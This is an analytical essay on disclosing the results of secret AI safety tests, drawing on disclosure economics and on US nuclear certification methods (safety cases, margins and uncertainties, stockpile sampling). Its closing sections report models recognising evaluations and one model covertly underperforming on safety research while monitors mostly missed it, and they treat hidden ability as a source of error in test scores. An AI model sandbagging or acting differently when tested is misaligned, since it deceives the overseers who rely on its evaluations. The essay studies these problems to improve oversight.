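Milgrom pointed out a weak spot in his own argument, which is that it assumes the buyer can check the statement "I have reported everything I know". Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, dropped that assumption to explain why company managers keep quiet about things like earnings forecasts, which would move the share price but would not change what the company earns. He argued that investors cannot be sure the manager has a forecast, so a manager with bad news can stay silent and pass for one with no news.

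Grossman's example of apple sellers shows how much protection this gives. Suppose every number of apples from 0 to 100 is equally likely, and half of all sellers don't know how many are in their boxes and can't prove that they don't know. Buyers can no longer treat an unlabeled box as empty. The ignorant sellers' boxes hold 50 apples on average, but sellers who know they have only a few also leave their boxes unlabeled, which lowers the average for unlabeled boxes to about 41. Any seller who knows they have fewer than 41 apples therefore does better by keeping quiet. Even if only one seller in ten is ignorant, an unlabeled box is still worth about 24 apples. The ignorant sellers lose, because their boxes are worth 50 apples on average but sell for less.

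Classification puts AI developers in the position of Dye's managers. Anthropic's September 2026 system card had no nuclear section, possibly because NNSA had not tested those models, had tested them and found nothing, had found something serious, or had told Anthropic not to mention the tests. Even Anthropic may not have known the details. Classification also makes good results less convincing. Grossman's sellers can prove their claims, but a developer who says that a model passed a secret test is more like the doctor in his paper who claims to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, because nobody can easily check the claim.

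Of the 1,000 models in the earlier example, the single reviewer passes 820 and fails 180. If every developer may announce its result, the ones who stay silent are those whose models failed. Only 40 of those 180 models are safe, so silence should lower an outsider's belief that a developer's model is safe from 0.80 to 0.22. If the law instead bars half the developers from announcing anything, regardless of their results, those 500 are silent along with the 90 others whose models failed. Of these 590 developers, 420 have safe models, so silence lowers the outsider's belief only to 0.71. The secrecy rule greatly benefits developers who know their models failed, although nobody wrote it for that purpose. Barred developers with safe models lose a little, which gives them some reason to want better rules.

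The same thing can happen without classification. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave the evaluators non-public information about the AI agents they use internally. Each company could "exit silently" at any point before it approved the use of that information. A company missing from the report may never have joined, or may have left when the findings looked bad. METR disclosed this arrangement and said it was not designed to provide robust accountability.

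### Rules that would make silence informative

Dye's problem goes away if outsiders know that a result exists. An agency could announce each test before it begins, giving the model version, the type of danger and the date by which a verdict is due, without revealing any test questions or answers. Outsiders would then know if a verdict was missing and could ask why, and a developer could no longer shop for a friendly reviewer in private.

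A review that the developer can veto has to be announced in advance. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states that Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, and that Anthropic made no redactions. That is useful to know about this review, but if Anthropic had vetoed it and nobody had announced it beforehand, the public might never have known it existed.

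Verdicts would be less vague if reviewers had to answer a standard list of questions with "yes", "no" or "could not determine", because they could not simply choose the most favorable true statement. Each question must cover only one claim. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A single verdict of "low risk" would have hidden the disagreement about the threshold.

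A verdict issued in a fixed form also needs a fixed threshold, or at least a public record of when the threshold changed. *Silent Revision* (2026) measures how often developers change their safety frameworks without saying so, and argues that they should disclose revisions to the frameworks as well as the results of audits against them. Some omissions may be unintentional, because the people who write the list of changes know which ones they intended and may overlook the rest.

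One objection to strict forms comes from a later model by Ronald Dye and Anne Beyer, in which a manager holds two pieces of information. According to Stanford GSB's summary of their work, a ban on half-truths may backfire because a firm that must disclose everything or nothing may disclose nothing. A fixed form therefore works only if the reviewer has to fill it in.

The last rule would be a duty to report failures, including those that no scheduled test was looking for. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes one. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers that block help with biological weapons did not run on Anthropic's human feedback platforms, where about 50,000 people had access to the models. Outsiders learned of this from the company's August report. Under a duty of prompt notice, they could have learned up to four months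 sooner. The duty could not have helped during the eleven-month gap because, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic had not noticed the problem. Outsiders should therefore take silence under such a rule to mean only that the developer knows of no failure.

Some failures are dangerous to announce before anyone has fixed them, as the encryption research of 2026 showed. A duty to disclose such failures could require notice to a committee of Congress first and to the public later. If public notice may lag by 90 days, the absence of a notice today is still evidence about conditions 90 days ago.

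The annual assessment of nuclear weapons follows versions of all three rules because it has fixed dates, a set question about testing and a duty to report problems. Congress can therefore draw conclusions from a missing letter or an evasive answer. Section 3 of Executive Order 14409 contains none of these rules.

### A public argument with sealed evidence

Even under the best rules, a verdict does not show how the reviewer reached it, but a safety case can. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) quotes a definition of a safety case as a "structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, and other industries, including carmaking and healthcare, have since adopted it.

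The argument and the evidence are separate things, so a developer can publish one and seal part of the other. Suppose a developer wants to show that its model gives no serious help to anyone trying to build a nuclear weapon. It might publish these four claims:

| Claim | Evidence | Who can see the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The tests cover every step at which a model could give serious help | The government's list of hard steps | People with clearance |
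| 2. The testers drew out the most the model can do | Hours spent, tools supplied, safeguards switched off | Anyone |
| 3. The model scored below the threshold on every test | Questions, answers and scores | People with clearance |
| 4. The released model is no more capable than the one tested | Version records, scores on unclassified tests | Anyone |

A reader without clearance can check whether the conclusion follows from the claims. Here it doesn't quite follow, because the testers used the tools they had and somebody may build better ones after the release. The argument needs either an expiry date or a fifth claim about future tools. The reader can also judge whether the testers spent enough time on the model and whether the version records match. The reader cannot check claims 1 and 3, but can ask someone with clearance whether the list of steps is complete and whether the scores were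 really below the threshold.

One outside review shows that people can find weaknesses in a safety case from its argument alone. Google DeepMind published a case that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing aims of its own. For *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), six people reviewed this case for about a day a week over three months, with little help from the company. DeepMind had argued that a misaligned model would need the stealth of a top human to do severe harm, because ordinary oversight stops everyone less skilled. In response, the reviewers cited two public incidents that involved no stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012, a bad software release cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million after 45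 minutes of erroneous orders. These examples weaken a step on which DeepMind's argument depended, though they do not show that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous.

The reviewers could not establish how widely Google used the model internally, and they had no access to any hazard analysis behind the case. DeepMind had labeled the support for its claim about human oversight "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found just a short paragraph with an analogy. If DeepMind had sealed that paragraph and published only the label, readers would probably have imagined something much more substantial. A public index of sealed evidence should therefore describe each item well enough to prevent this, for example by giving its length, its method and who produced it.

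### How much doubt remains

A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a safety case. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox et al., 2025) applies a method called Assurance 2.0 to an argument that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Under this method, a claim counts as unsupported until someone refutes every defeater raised against it, and so does every claim that depends on it, including the top-level claim. This rule is severe when the evidence is sealed, because an outsider who doubts that the list of hard steps is complete can neither confirm nor refute the doubt, and the whole case remains unsupported for that outsider. A reviewer with clearance may be able to refute the same doubt quickly, and could then publish the list of defeaters and mark which ones the sealed evidence refuted.

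*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes a table of defeaters for a worked example. One defeater, still open, is that the top claim's target of 1 in 10,000 has no derivation and no assessment of how confident anyone should be in it. The paper adds that an open defeater shows only where more evidence or argument is needed, not that the case will fail.

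Barrett and colleagues also tried to quantify the remaining confidence. They compared the task to judging a weather forecaster. If forecasts of "sunny tomorrow" have been wrong one time in 20, such a forecast deserves 95% confidence. They used two methods to combine the parts of an argument. The product method multiplies the confidence in each part. The sum-of-doubts method adds up the doubt in each part (1 minus the confidence) and subtracts the total from 1 to get a minimum confidence for the whole argument.

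They tested the product method and the sum-of-doubts method on a seven-part fragment of a safety case, which argued that a developer could detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days. To be 95% confident in the fragment, they needed about 99.3% confidence in every part, since 0.993 to the seventh power is about 0.95. With lower, made-up numbers, including 0.6 for one part, the product method gave 0.2 and the sum-of-doubts method gave a negative number, which they rounded up. A full safety case has many more parts. They concluded that reaching such confidence would be very hard, although several different arguments for the same claim might help.

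The product method works only if the parts fail independently. Barrett and colleagues list independence as an assumption of the sum-of-doubts method too, but the minimum confidence that method gives holds without it, because the chance that at least one part fails cannot exceed the sum of the separate chances. The sum-of-doubts method is therefore safer for outsiders, who cannot see whether two pieces of withheld evidence share a flaw.

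Suppose a reader of the four-claim nuclear argument is 99% confident in each of the two open claims and, on a reviewer's word, 95% confident in each of the two sealed ones. The doubts add up to 12 points, 10 of them from the sealed claims, so the reader can be at least 88% confident that the argument holds. Publishing more about the open claims could raise that minimum to at most 90%. To raise it further, the reader would need better grounds for trusting the reviewer. The model may be safe even if the argument for its safety fails.

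The contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August shows that the company has moved toward this format, with numbered claims, several with numbered sub-claims, and a section on redactions. Claim 3 is that severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is "very unlikely" in the models covered. Four lines of argument support it, though each alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". They can together support the stronger conclusion only if they don't all fail for the same reason. One line rests on experience with earlier models and another on tests of the current ones. The report lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes, and even a reader who hasn't seen the redacted passages can recognize that this could weaken both lines at once.

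A skeptic could object that this gives the format too much credit. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies do not yet make standardized claims about risk that anyone can cleanly verify or falsify, so talk of auditing them is premature. For example, no single event would disprove a claim that something is "very unlikely." Cotra argues that sealing the evidence makes things worse, because the field cannot develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgment. This is a strong objection to sealing evidence by habit, but a weaker one to sealing evidence like the list of hard steps in building a bomb, which nobody should publish for the sake of better standards.

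Much of what companies withhold is not of that kind. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gave its main conclusions in full, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. When the chair of a House of Commons committee asked about the redactions, White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, replied that the company could not provide the unredacted report or the missing information. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee can still examine METR's reasoning, but it has to trust METR about the redacted evidence.

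## Simulation and calculated margins

A reviewer allowed to read the sealed part of a safety case still has to decide how much the evidence proves. The directors of the US weapons laboratories face that problem every year because they cannot settle disagreements about a weapon by detonating it. They rely heavily on computer simulations and on quantification of margins and uncertainties (QMU).

### Codes in place of explosions

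A weapons code is a program that simulates what happens inside an exploding weapon in very short time steps. Users enter the shapes of the parts and the measured properties of the materials. The code applies the equations of physics to calculate how the materials move and heat up and how much total energy the weapon releases, called its yield.

Designers already used simulation codes when they could still run nuclear tests, but they had limited trust in the codes. Goodwin and Juzaitis (2006), in *National Certification Methodology for the Nuclear Weapons Stockpile*, the laboratories' founding paper on QMU, write that many of the physical models were incomplete or inaccurate, and that designers often added ad hoc multipliers to make the results match their experiments. The codes worked best for designs that lay between ones the laboratories had already tested.

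Years after testing ended, the laboratories still used some of these adjustable numbers, which they call knobs, to stand in for physics that nobody fully understands. The National Research Council's *Use of the QMU Methodology*, a chapter of a 2009 review requested by Congress, identifies four knobs and describes them as the largest gap in scientific understanding of a nuclear explosion.

To check a code, the staff use it to simulate some of the more than 1,000 past tests and compare the results with the archived measurements. They also compare the code's predictions with non-nuclear experiments, such as taking X-ray pictures of parts as ordinary explosives crush them, or using lasers to study materials at extreme temperatures and pressures. If a part has aged, they measure how the material has changed, enter the new values and run the simulation again.

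George Miller, Livermore's director from 2006 to 2012, thinks this now works well. In *Stockpile Stewardship and Nuclear Testing* (2025), he writes that the laboratories' supercomputers are ten million times more capable than they were thirty years ago. In the testing era, designers often had to calibrate a code differently for different tests of the same family of weapons. Today one simulation can often match every test of a broad category of designs without significant recalibration. This is progress because a code with fewer free adjustments is less likely to match the archive merely because someone tuned it to. But Miller adds that no single approach can yet reproduce the whole archive.

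His best example of progress is also a warning. In the 1960s, Livermore's simulations of its own tests seemed to show that energy was not conserved, which is impossible. Physicists took about five decades to find out why, and by then testing had stopped. So for decades the laboratories designed and certified weapons with codes they knew were wrong about something basic. They managed because they could test and mostly stayed close to designs that had worked.

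A code's agreement with an old test is therefore weaker evidence than it might seem. Miller himself points out that designers could infer a device's yield and a few other broad features from a test but seldom learned why it behaved that way. A code can predict the right yield because two errors cancel out. The National Research Council found that the laboratories did not separately estimate the errors caused by modeling a weapon on too coarse a grid, so they could mistake a numerical error for an error in the physics.

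The council also criticized the usual way of estimating uncertainty, which was to vary the inputs and see how much the answer changed. This often relied on an unstated assumption that an imperfect code is "somehow good at calculating sensitivities to input variations". The council saw no clear way to estimate how accurate a simulation would be for an experiment nobody had yet done, except by relying heavily on expert judgment.

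### Gates, margins and uncertainties

Under QMU, experts divide the weapon's operation into stages. A performance gate is the range within which some physical quantity must fall at a given stage for the weapon to work. The margin, M, is the distance between the value the experts expect and the edge of the gate. The uncertainty, U, is their estimate of how wrong that distance could be. Goodwin and Juzaitis divide M by U to get a "confidence ratio", which they say should be significantly above 1 for every critical item.

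JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, reviewed the method in the summer of 2004. In *Quantifications of Margins and Uncertainties (QMU)*, Eardley, Abarbanel and colleagues (2005) explain gates by comparing a weapon to a gasoline engine. Once the spark is strong enough to burn the fuel, a stronger spark makes almost no difference. Below a certain strength, the engine's output suddenly collapses, and the laboratories call this threshold a cliff. Ordinary error analysis assumes that a small change in the input makes a small change in the output. That assumption fails near a cliff, so it is more useful to ask how far away the cliff is.

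In this invented example, the fuel needs a spark of 20 units and a new ignition system delivers 50, so M is 30. The spark may be as much as 8 units weaker than the engineers think, and the fuel may need as much as 4 units more, so U is 12 and M/U is 2.5. Ten years later the worn system delivers 38 units, and the engineers know less about it, so the spark may be as much as 14 units weaker than they think. M and U are now both 18, so M/U is 1. In the worst case, a spark of 24 units meets fuel that needs 24, and the engine only just starts. The engineers can raise M by fitting a new part or reduce U by taking better measurements.

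The ratio means little unless its users say how they defined M and U. Eardley and colleagues define the margin as what remains after subtracting U, which lowers every ratio by 1, so the new engine would score 1.5. They note that others use the simpler definition.

The meaning of U matters even more. If U covers every possible error, any ratio above 1 is enough. But U may be one standard deviation, a measure of typical spread that errors often exceed. If the errors follow a bell curve, a ratio of 2 then leaves about a 1 in 44 chance of failure. If U is two standard deviations, the chance at the same ratio is about 1 in 30,000. Neither figure holds if extreme errors are more common than a bell curve implies, as they are when a part may be broken.

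The ratio also doesn't show what kind of uncertainty it includes. The National Research Council compared two hypothetical stockpiles. In one, 10% of the devices will fail because of loose manufacturing. In the other, the devices are nearly identical, and there is a 10% chance that all of them will fail because the designers are wrong about a material. Using two devices instead of one raises the chance that at least one works from 90% to 99% in the first stockpile, but leaves it at 90% in the second.

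### What the reviewers found

Eardley and colleagues called QMU "highly promising" but unfinished. The laboratories briefed them in detail on several weapons, and M/U lay between 2 and 10 for most of the possible failures the laboratories had studied. One component had an unsatisfactory ratio, so the laboratory changed the design to improve the ratio, which slightly reduced another part's margin. The method had therefore helped to find a weak point and direct money to it, though it could do this only for failures that somebody had already thought of.

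The people using QMU disagreed about what it was. Managers mostly saw it as a way to organize research and explain their priorities. Some scientists thought it was a form of statistics. Eardley and colleagues rejected that view because there had been too few tests of any one function in any one weapon. Some senior designers feared that their younger colleagues would rely on simulations and neglect the data from real explosions. JASON's reviewers urged the laboratories to write an authoritative definition.

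Eardley and colleagues' most useful suggestion for outsiders addressed whether the experts deserve to be believed, which no code can calculate. NASA had once put the chance of a fatal Space Shuttle crash at one in 100,000, and then lost two Shuttles. From informal conversations with laboratory staff, Eardley and colleagues estimated that about 24 of nearly 1,200 US nuclear tests, or about 2%, had confounded the people who planned them. They proposed that a historian with no ties to weapons work count the cases properly and that the government publish the rate. Outsiders could then learn something about the experts' reliability without learning how any weapon works. But the rate would describe experts who could frequently check their predictions against real tests, and their successors might do worse without that feedback.

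The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined QMU and NNSA's management of it in *Nuclear Weapons* (2006). GAO reported that the two design laboratories applied the method differently. Livermore listed possible failures and showed GAO a single ratio for an important one. Los Alamos listed gates and preferred not to calculate a single ratio, partly because the Defense Department might think the method was more formal than it was. Sandia's officials said they had long used their own version and the other two laboratories had left them out, while Livermore's officials said Sandia had chosen not to take part. *Toward a More Rigorous Application of Margins and Uncertainties* (Diegert, Klenke and colleagues, 2007) later set out Sandia's framework.

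GAO also found that NNSA had poorly integrated research plans, inconsistent milestones, no formal requirement for yearly technical reviews and inadequate measures of progress. NNSA had said that QMU was 10% complete at the end of fiscal year 2004, but its officials could not show how they had measured this. One NNSA document gave 2010 as the deadline for completion, while another described work continuing until 2014. GAO made five recommendations. NNSA agreed that it needed to manage the work better, but objected that it had already put QMU into effective use and that GAO had not given it enough credit.

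GAO also reported that an NNSA advisory council had seen no evidence of any method, even in principle, for combining the ratios for separate stages into an overall probability that a weapon will work. The laboratories replied that they did not attempt this and only made sure that the margin exceeded the uncertainty for each critical factor. So an outsider who learns that every ratio is above 1 still does not know how likely the weapon is to work.

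Three years later, the National Research Council judged QMU "sound and valuable" and encouraged the laboratories to use it more. By then it had led Los Alamos to make two design changes to one warhead and to close a nine-year investigation. But the Council's chapter *QMU and the Annual Assessment Review* shows how little of the yearly verdict depended on it. A Sandia representative described his laboratory in the summer of 2007 as "one percent QMU-ized". In that year's assessment, the laboratories had explicitly applied QMU to only one performance measure per warhead, the one they assumed was most important.

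The laboratories still defined U differently in 2007. A table in the National Research Council's *Comparison and Contrast of the Use of QMU* shows that it meant two standard deviations at Los Alamos but one at Livermore and Sandia, so a ratio of 2 from Los Alamos was a much stronger claim than the same ratio from Livermore. The council welcomed different methods, since laboratories can learn from comparing them, but called the different definitions unnecessary and confusing. It also warned that blind use of QMU could hide a failure, because a change that improves the margin at one gate may cause trouble somewhere nobody is measuring.

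### The dispute over certifying without tests

In late 2025, President Trump ordered nuclear testing to resume, giving as his reason that other countries were testing. The order did not follow from a finding by the laboratories that a weapon needed a test. They had completed that year's certification a few weeks earlier, on 22 September, according to AFSA's *Is Nuclear Testing Needed?*. The National Institute for Public Policy's *Should the United States Resume Nuclear Testing?* (2026), the proceedings of a December 2025 symposium, quotes Trump's energy secretary as saying that the American tests would be "non-critical explosions".

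In February 2026, a State Department official accused China of having secretly conducted a nuclear explosive test on 22 June 2020. Schneider (2026), in *Why President Trump Ordered the Resumption of U.S. Nuclear Testing*, notes that the international monitoring network recorded two very small seismic events that day, 12 seconds apart. He argues that covert Russian and Chinese tests justify American ones. Such covert tests might well help Russia and China improve their weapons, but they do not affect whether American weapons work. NNSA set off its underground chemical explosion in September 2026 to get better at detecting low-yield nuclear tests. CISAC's *Resumed U.S. Nuclear Testing?* points out that an American nuclear test would take time to prepare, since the Biden administration's goal was to be able to conduct one within 36 months of a decision.

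In *The Scientific Foundation for Assessing the Nuclear Performance of Weapons* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2019), John Hopkins and David Sharp make an older, technical argument that confidence in the weapons is eroding however good the science becomes. Nearly all the archived tests used newly made devices, but the weapons have since aged, and the laboratories have replaced or modified parts of them. Small changes may have large effects because a nuclear explosion is strongly nonlinear, and several changes may act together. Hopkins and Sharp accept that someone may one day build a code that predicts all this correctly. But they object that nobody could know it did, because the only unequivocal proof is a record of correct predictions about weapons in their present condition.

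They also think the standard of proof has dropped. Designers used to have direct evidence that a weapon performed properly, but the laboratories now rely on a lack of evidence that it performs unacceptably.

Mark Schneider, a former Pentagon official, made the charge more bluntly in a 2025 paper that Miller's assessment responds to. He compared stewardship to putting aircraft into service without flight tests. At the symposium he pointed out that after the moratorium of 1958 to 1961, four weapon designs in the stockpile turned out to have problems that only further tests could resolve. His source was a 1987 Livermore report to Congress whose first author was George Miller.

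Miller replies that much of that history comes from the early development of the stockpile, and that such faults are extremely unlikely today. He denies that tests alone ever certified weapons. With very few exceptions, the laboratories never tested a weapon under conditions close to those of military use, so experts always had to infer how it would perform in other conditions. They can measure some effects of ageing directly and study others in scaled-down experiments. Miller has changed his mind since March 1992, when he told Congress that further limits on testing would be imprudent. But he led a laboratory that the new program paid for, and most of the successes he cites are still secret.

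Miller is confident only if changes stay well within the range of designs the laboratories have tested and leave enough margin. The National Research Council took a similar view of new warheads in 2009. It thought the laboratories could in principle certify one without a test if the design was close enough to tested ones, but told them to look for ways to quantify "closeness". Hopkins and Sharp would presumably answer that nobody knows in advance which small differences matter.

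The two sides also disagree about what a few tests would achieve. Miller thinks demonstration tests would probably succeed and make the laboratories overconfident, which he already considers the main risk there. His objection is fair if the worry is that a few weapons are faulty, but weaker if every weapon of one type might share a mistake, as in the council's second invented stockpile, because a single explosion could then expose it. The test would still cover only one set of conditions.

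Schneider also complains that the laboratories have a vested interest in saying that tests are unnecessary. Franklin Miller, a former Pentagon official, told the symposium that O'Leary, the energy secretary in the 1993 bargain, later threatened the laboratory directors' budgets when they favored allowing very small nuclear tests under the treaty, and "they caved". Miller is recalling an argument he lost. He nevertheless accepts the directors' current judgment that testing is unnecessary, and would change his position only if an annual assessment concluded otherwise.

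### A prediction that failed in public

Outsiders can check the laboratories' forecasts in at least one related field. The National Ignition Facility at Livermore uses lasers to compress and heat a tiny capsule of hydrogen fuel. The aim was ignition, a fusion reaction that releases more energy than the lasers deliver. Weapons scientists worked on it, using similar physics and the same kind of codes, in much the same scientific culture. When JASON reviewed QMU, the facility's scientists hoped to achieve ignition by 2010.

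Simulations had predicted success, but the campaign to achieve ignition ended in September 2012 far short of its goal. The facility achieved ignition in December 2022. Miller, who led the program that built the facility, presents this success as evidence that the laboratories' approach can solve problems of this kind, but he does not mention the 2012 failure.

The failure shows that capable people with excellent computers can be confidently wrong about an experiment they have studied for years. They eventually corrected themselves, but they had a decade of further laser shots in which to do it, and each shot exposed a difference between the prediction and the result. The laboratories have no equivalent for a complete nuclear weapon, so the eventual success is good evidence for combining simulation with experiment and weaker evidence for relying on simulation without a final test.

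However, ignition was much harder to predict than the behavior of an ageing weapon. Nobody had ever achieved it in a laboratory, whereas stockpiled weapons descend from designs that exploded successfully. The failure therefore supports Miller's own condition that simulation deserves trust near tested designs and much less far from them.

In 1997 the National Academy of Sciences reported that ignition "appears likely", but Miller, citing a private communication, writes that the academy's experts privately gave it a 50/50 chance. If so, anyone who relied on the published wording would have been more confident than the experts were.

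### A margin for a model's score

Testers can apply the same arithmetic to a frontier model. A safety claim requires the score to stay below a threshold, so the margin M is the threshold minus the score. Suppose testers treat a model as dangerous if it scores 50% on some test, and the model they are testing scores 30%. M is then 20 points. Better elicitation might add 10 points, and the limited number of questions might have lowered the score by 4. If the testers add these two uncertainties, U is 14 points and M/U is about 1.4.

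If the model may be hiding up to 15 points of ability, U rises to 29 and M/U falls to 0.7, so the same score no longer supports the claim.

The result also depends on how testers combine the doubts. Eardley and colleagues describe adding them as the conservative method. The customary method for independent errors is to take the square root of the sum of their squares, because such errors are rarely all large in the same direction at once. The table below applies both methods to the invented model, whose margin is always 20 points. The last row adds 10 points of doubt about where the threshold belongs.

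| Doubts included | M/U by addition | M/U by squares |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation (10), sampling (4) | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| The same, plus hidden ability (15) | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| The same, plus the threshold (10) | 0.5 | 0.95 |

In the second row, whether the model passes depends on the method. Addition is better there because a model that hides its ability would presumably also resist the testers' efforts to draw it out, so the two doubts are not independent.

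The doubt in the last row has no close parallel in an engine. A spark that is too weak fails to ignite the fuel, and engineers can find that limit by experiment. But no particular real-world change is known to occur when a model's score rises from 49% to 51%. Testers choose the threshold by judgment, so it should have its own uncertainty.

Weapons scientists have some basis for estimating U, because their codes use well-tested physics and they can compare the results with real explosions. Nobody has a comparable, validated theory of what models can do. Developers can forecast some general measures of performance from the amount of training, but they cannot calculate whether a given model will get someone past a given obstacle. The 10 points for elicitation in the example are therefore little more than a guess. Experimental supporting software more than doubled Opus 4.6's score on one test,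 and a similar gain would take the invented model from 30% to over 60%.

Without such a theory, it is also hard to tell when a new model is similar enough to an old one for earlier tests to still apply. Even if a developer changes a model only slightly, or only connects it to a new tool, nobody can be sure in advance that the effect on a dangerous capability will be small. A model much more capable than its predecessors is more like the first attempts at ignition than like a refurbished warhead.

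The council's two stockpiles matter here as well. Every user of a released model gets the same model. If the testers misjudge its ability, they misjudge every copy, and testing more copies will not reveal the mistake.

In one respect, the developer's task is easier than the laboratories'. A weapon must pass every gate to work, so the laboratories need a margin at all of them. Someone trying to build a weapon with a model's help must also get through every essential stage, so a developer could base a safety claim on a large margin at a single hard stage, provided the person could not get past that stage another way.

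AI testers can run the complete test as often as they like, an opportunity the weapons laboratories have lost. Before testing each new model, they could write down the score they expect and their estimate of U, and later publish how often the result fell outside that range. An agency could do this for a secret test too. It would produce the kind of record that Hopkins and Sharp ask for, but only for test scores, not for real danger.

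### A test object that can react

Unlike aging plutonium, a model might recognize a test and behave differently. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that a pre-release frontier model had considered, in nearly every case, that it might be in an evaluation of its alignment. Testers therefore cannot assume that the model behaved as it would have with an ordinary user, although the finding does not show that its behavior changed as a result.

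OpenAI reported a month earlier that one of its models had done worse work on some safety research tasks without saying so, and that its monitors had mostly missed this. The company found the gap by comparing the model's work on similar coding tasks presented either as safety research or as capabilities work. These were not tests for dangerous knowledge, so the 15 points in the example cannot be taken from the size of this gap. But the finding shows that a model can underperform selectively and covertly, which makes it hard to justify leaving that term out of U.

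Unlike sampling error, the error from hidden ability does not shrink when testers ask more questions. If a model holds back in every run, testers could repeat the test 10,000 times and get a precise score that is still 15 points too low. The error also goes in only one direction, because a model can underperform on purpose but cannot fake a correct answer to a hard question.

Testers can try to measure the effect by presenting equally difficult tasks in different settings and comparing the scores, as OpenAI does. A large difference would reveal hidden ability, but a model that holds back in every setting would show no difference. Testers could also train a model to conceal a skill they know it has, then see how much of the skill their colleagues recover. If the colleagues typically recover all but 5 points, then 5 points is a reasonable first estimate of the shortfall for similar models.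 That estimate may be too low for a model that learned to hide its skills on its own, or for one more capable than any the testers have practiced on.

More capable models are likely to make this worse. As scores rise toward the threshold, M shrinks. If models also get better at recognizing tests and concealing what they can do, U grows, and the ratio can fall quickly even when scores rise slowly.

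An agency that conducts secret tests could publish a single line for each model and danger, such as "margin 20 points, elicitation 10, sampling 4, hidden ability not assessed". This would reveal no questions or answers, although officials might reasonably withhold a very small margin because attackers could use it to choose which model to try. Readers would have to remember Los Alamos's worry that a ratio makes a judgment look more exact than it is. But they could see which doubts the testers had counted, and they would know from "not assessed" that the ratio left out a doubt large enough to reverse the verdict.

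## Sampling weapons in storage and monitoring models in use

A simulation can show what a worn part would do to a weapon, but the laboratories first have to find the wear. They do this through stockpile surveillance, in which staff withdraw some weapons of each type every year, take them apart and examine them. The findings go into the annual assessment. Copies of a frontier model are all the same, so sampling them in this way would reveal nothing. The nearest equivalent is to watch what happens when people use the model.

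Sandia Lab News' *Stockpile surveillance program overview*, an article from the early 2000s, describes the routine then. Staff drew 11 weapons at random each year from each of nine types, about 100 in all. Eight of each 11 usually went to a laboratory at the Pantex plant in Texas for more than 400 tests, some in extreme heat or cold. The military flew at least three of each type without their nuclear parts. A missile flight destroys the test weapon, so if something went wrong, engineers had to work from radio signals and what observers had seen.

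The National Nuclear Security Administration's *Fiscal Year 2025 Stockpile Stewardship and Management Plan* (2024) describes much the same routine. If staff find an anomaly that could affect a weapon's safety or performance, or the military reports one from the field, engineers decide whether to open a "significant finding investigation". The investigation may run through several annual assessments, and it ends once the engineers have determined how the anomaly affects the weapon and whether further action is needed. The laboratories include the investigation's report in their yearly reviews.

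### The arithmetic of 11 weapons a year

Surveillance began in 1958 and was originally aimed mainly at production defects, according to the National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012). The laboratories still use a sampling rule from that approach, known as 90/90/2. If 10% of the weapons of one type share a defect, the sample should have a 90% chance of including at least one defective weapon within two years. A Los Alamos engineer quoted in *Weapons surveillance* (Coggeshall, 2021) describes the program the same way.

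If a share *p* of the weapons have the defect, the chance that *n* weapons drawn at random are all sound is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of drawing at least one defective weapon is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a defect in 10% of weapons and a sample of 22, that chance is 1 − 0.9^22, or about 90%. For a defect in 1% of weapons, it is 1 − 0.99^22, or about 20%. To have a 90% chance of drawing at least one weapon with the rarer defect, staff would need to examine 230 weapons, which would take 21 years at 11 a year.

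The formula assumes a very large stockpile. The official sample sizes listed in Raboin (2013), *Applying QMU to Nuclear Weapon Stewardship*, fall from 22 for a stockpile of 532 or more weapons to 11 for one of 20 to 23. Accounts of the number of weapons sampled each year also differ. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Risky Business* gives it as 13, which would raise the two-year chance to about 94%.

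Raboin, who worked at Livermore, thinks the two-year period is misleading. Sampling 11 weapons in a single year gives only a 69% chance of catching a defect present in 10% of the stockpile. If managers cut the sample to nine a year but counted over three years, they could advertise a 94% chance while doing less work. He recommends that they always report both the yearly chance and the cumulative chance over the weapon's whole life. A developer who reports "no incidents since launch" can also make its monitoring look better by counting over a long enough period.

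The rule also assumes that testing a defective weapon always reveals the defect. *Defect Types and Surveillance Strategies for One-Shot Items*, a paper from Sandia, calls this the foremost assumption. If the tests reveal a defect only half the time, the 90% chance of finding it falls to 68%. Some defects also appear only in flight, and few of the sampled weapons are flight-tested. In November 1992, the Energy Department cut flight tests of warheads for land-based missiles from three a year to two. Its officials told congressional auditors that a flight-only defect now had to affect 22% of the warheads, up from 18%, for testers to have a 90% chance of finding it. The formula gives about 18% for 12 tests over four years but about 25% for eight, so the officials' 22% looks slightly optimistic.

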